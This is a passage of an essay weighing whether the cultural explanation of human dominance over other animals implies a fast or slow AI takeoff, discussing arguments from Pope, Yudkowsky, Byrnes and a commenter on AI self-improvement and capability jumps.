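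When OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, Byrnes wrote that publicly available models could sometimes recognize a bad idea but could not permanently correct what they knew as a result. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is good evidence that they can go beyond what people have taught them. But computers can check proofs, and no comparable method exists for checking a business plan or a military strategy. Reliable judgment in such areas, together with lasting memory, could be a threshold that AI has yet to cross, however well it absorbs existing knowledge.

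### What follows for the speed of takeoff

The cultural explanation of human power implies a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky expects only if AI already has the crucial abilities or developers are improving them steadily, and only if no other large threshold lies ahead. Pope thinks takeoff could still be fast if AI came to contribute more than people do to AI research, or if it could collect useful new data much faster than human scientists. He expects either development to cause a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many thousands of times faster than the previous one.

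The cooperative account can also support predictions of a fast takeoff. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* argues that if humans surpassed other animals by transmitting knowledge, AI should have a much larger advantage, because it can transmit knowledge far better. This argument holds only if AI can also create and select knowledge, and if slow experiments, shortages of computing power and the tendency of copies to repeat one another's mistakes do not hold it back too much.

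The human case is a poor guide to how long this would take. Yudkowsky notes that 10,000 years of human progress is an eyeblink in evolutionary time, and suggests that AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month. This assumes that AI progress will be as fast relative to AI training as human culture was relative to genetic evolution. But culture changed faster than genes because people learn within a lifetime, while genetic change takes many generations. How fast AI can accumulate knowledge depends on how quickly it can think and test its ideas, which has no fixed relation to how long developers took to train it.

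The human leap may be almost no evidence for or against sudden jumps in AI capability. Pope argues that we understand the leap's cause and that it does not apply to AI. His critics can reach much the same conclusion by arguing that nobody understands the cause well enough to apply it to AI. In both cases, someone who gave sudden jumps a 20 percent chance before considering the human leap should return to 20 percent, not go below it. Removing an argument for a fast takeoff does not support a slow one, which would take evidence about AI itself.
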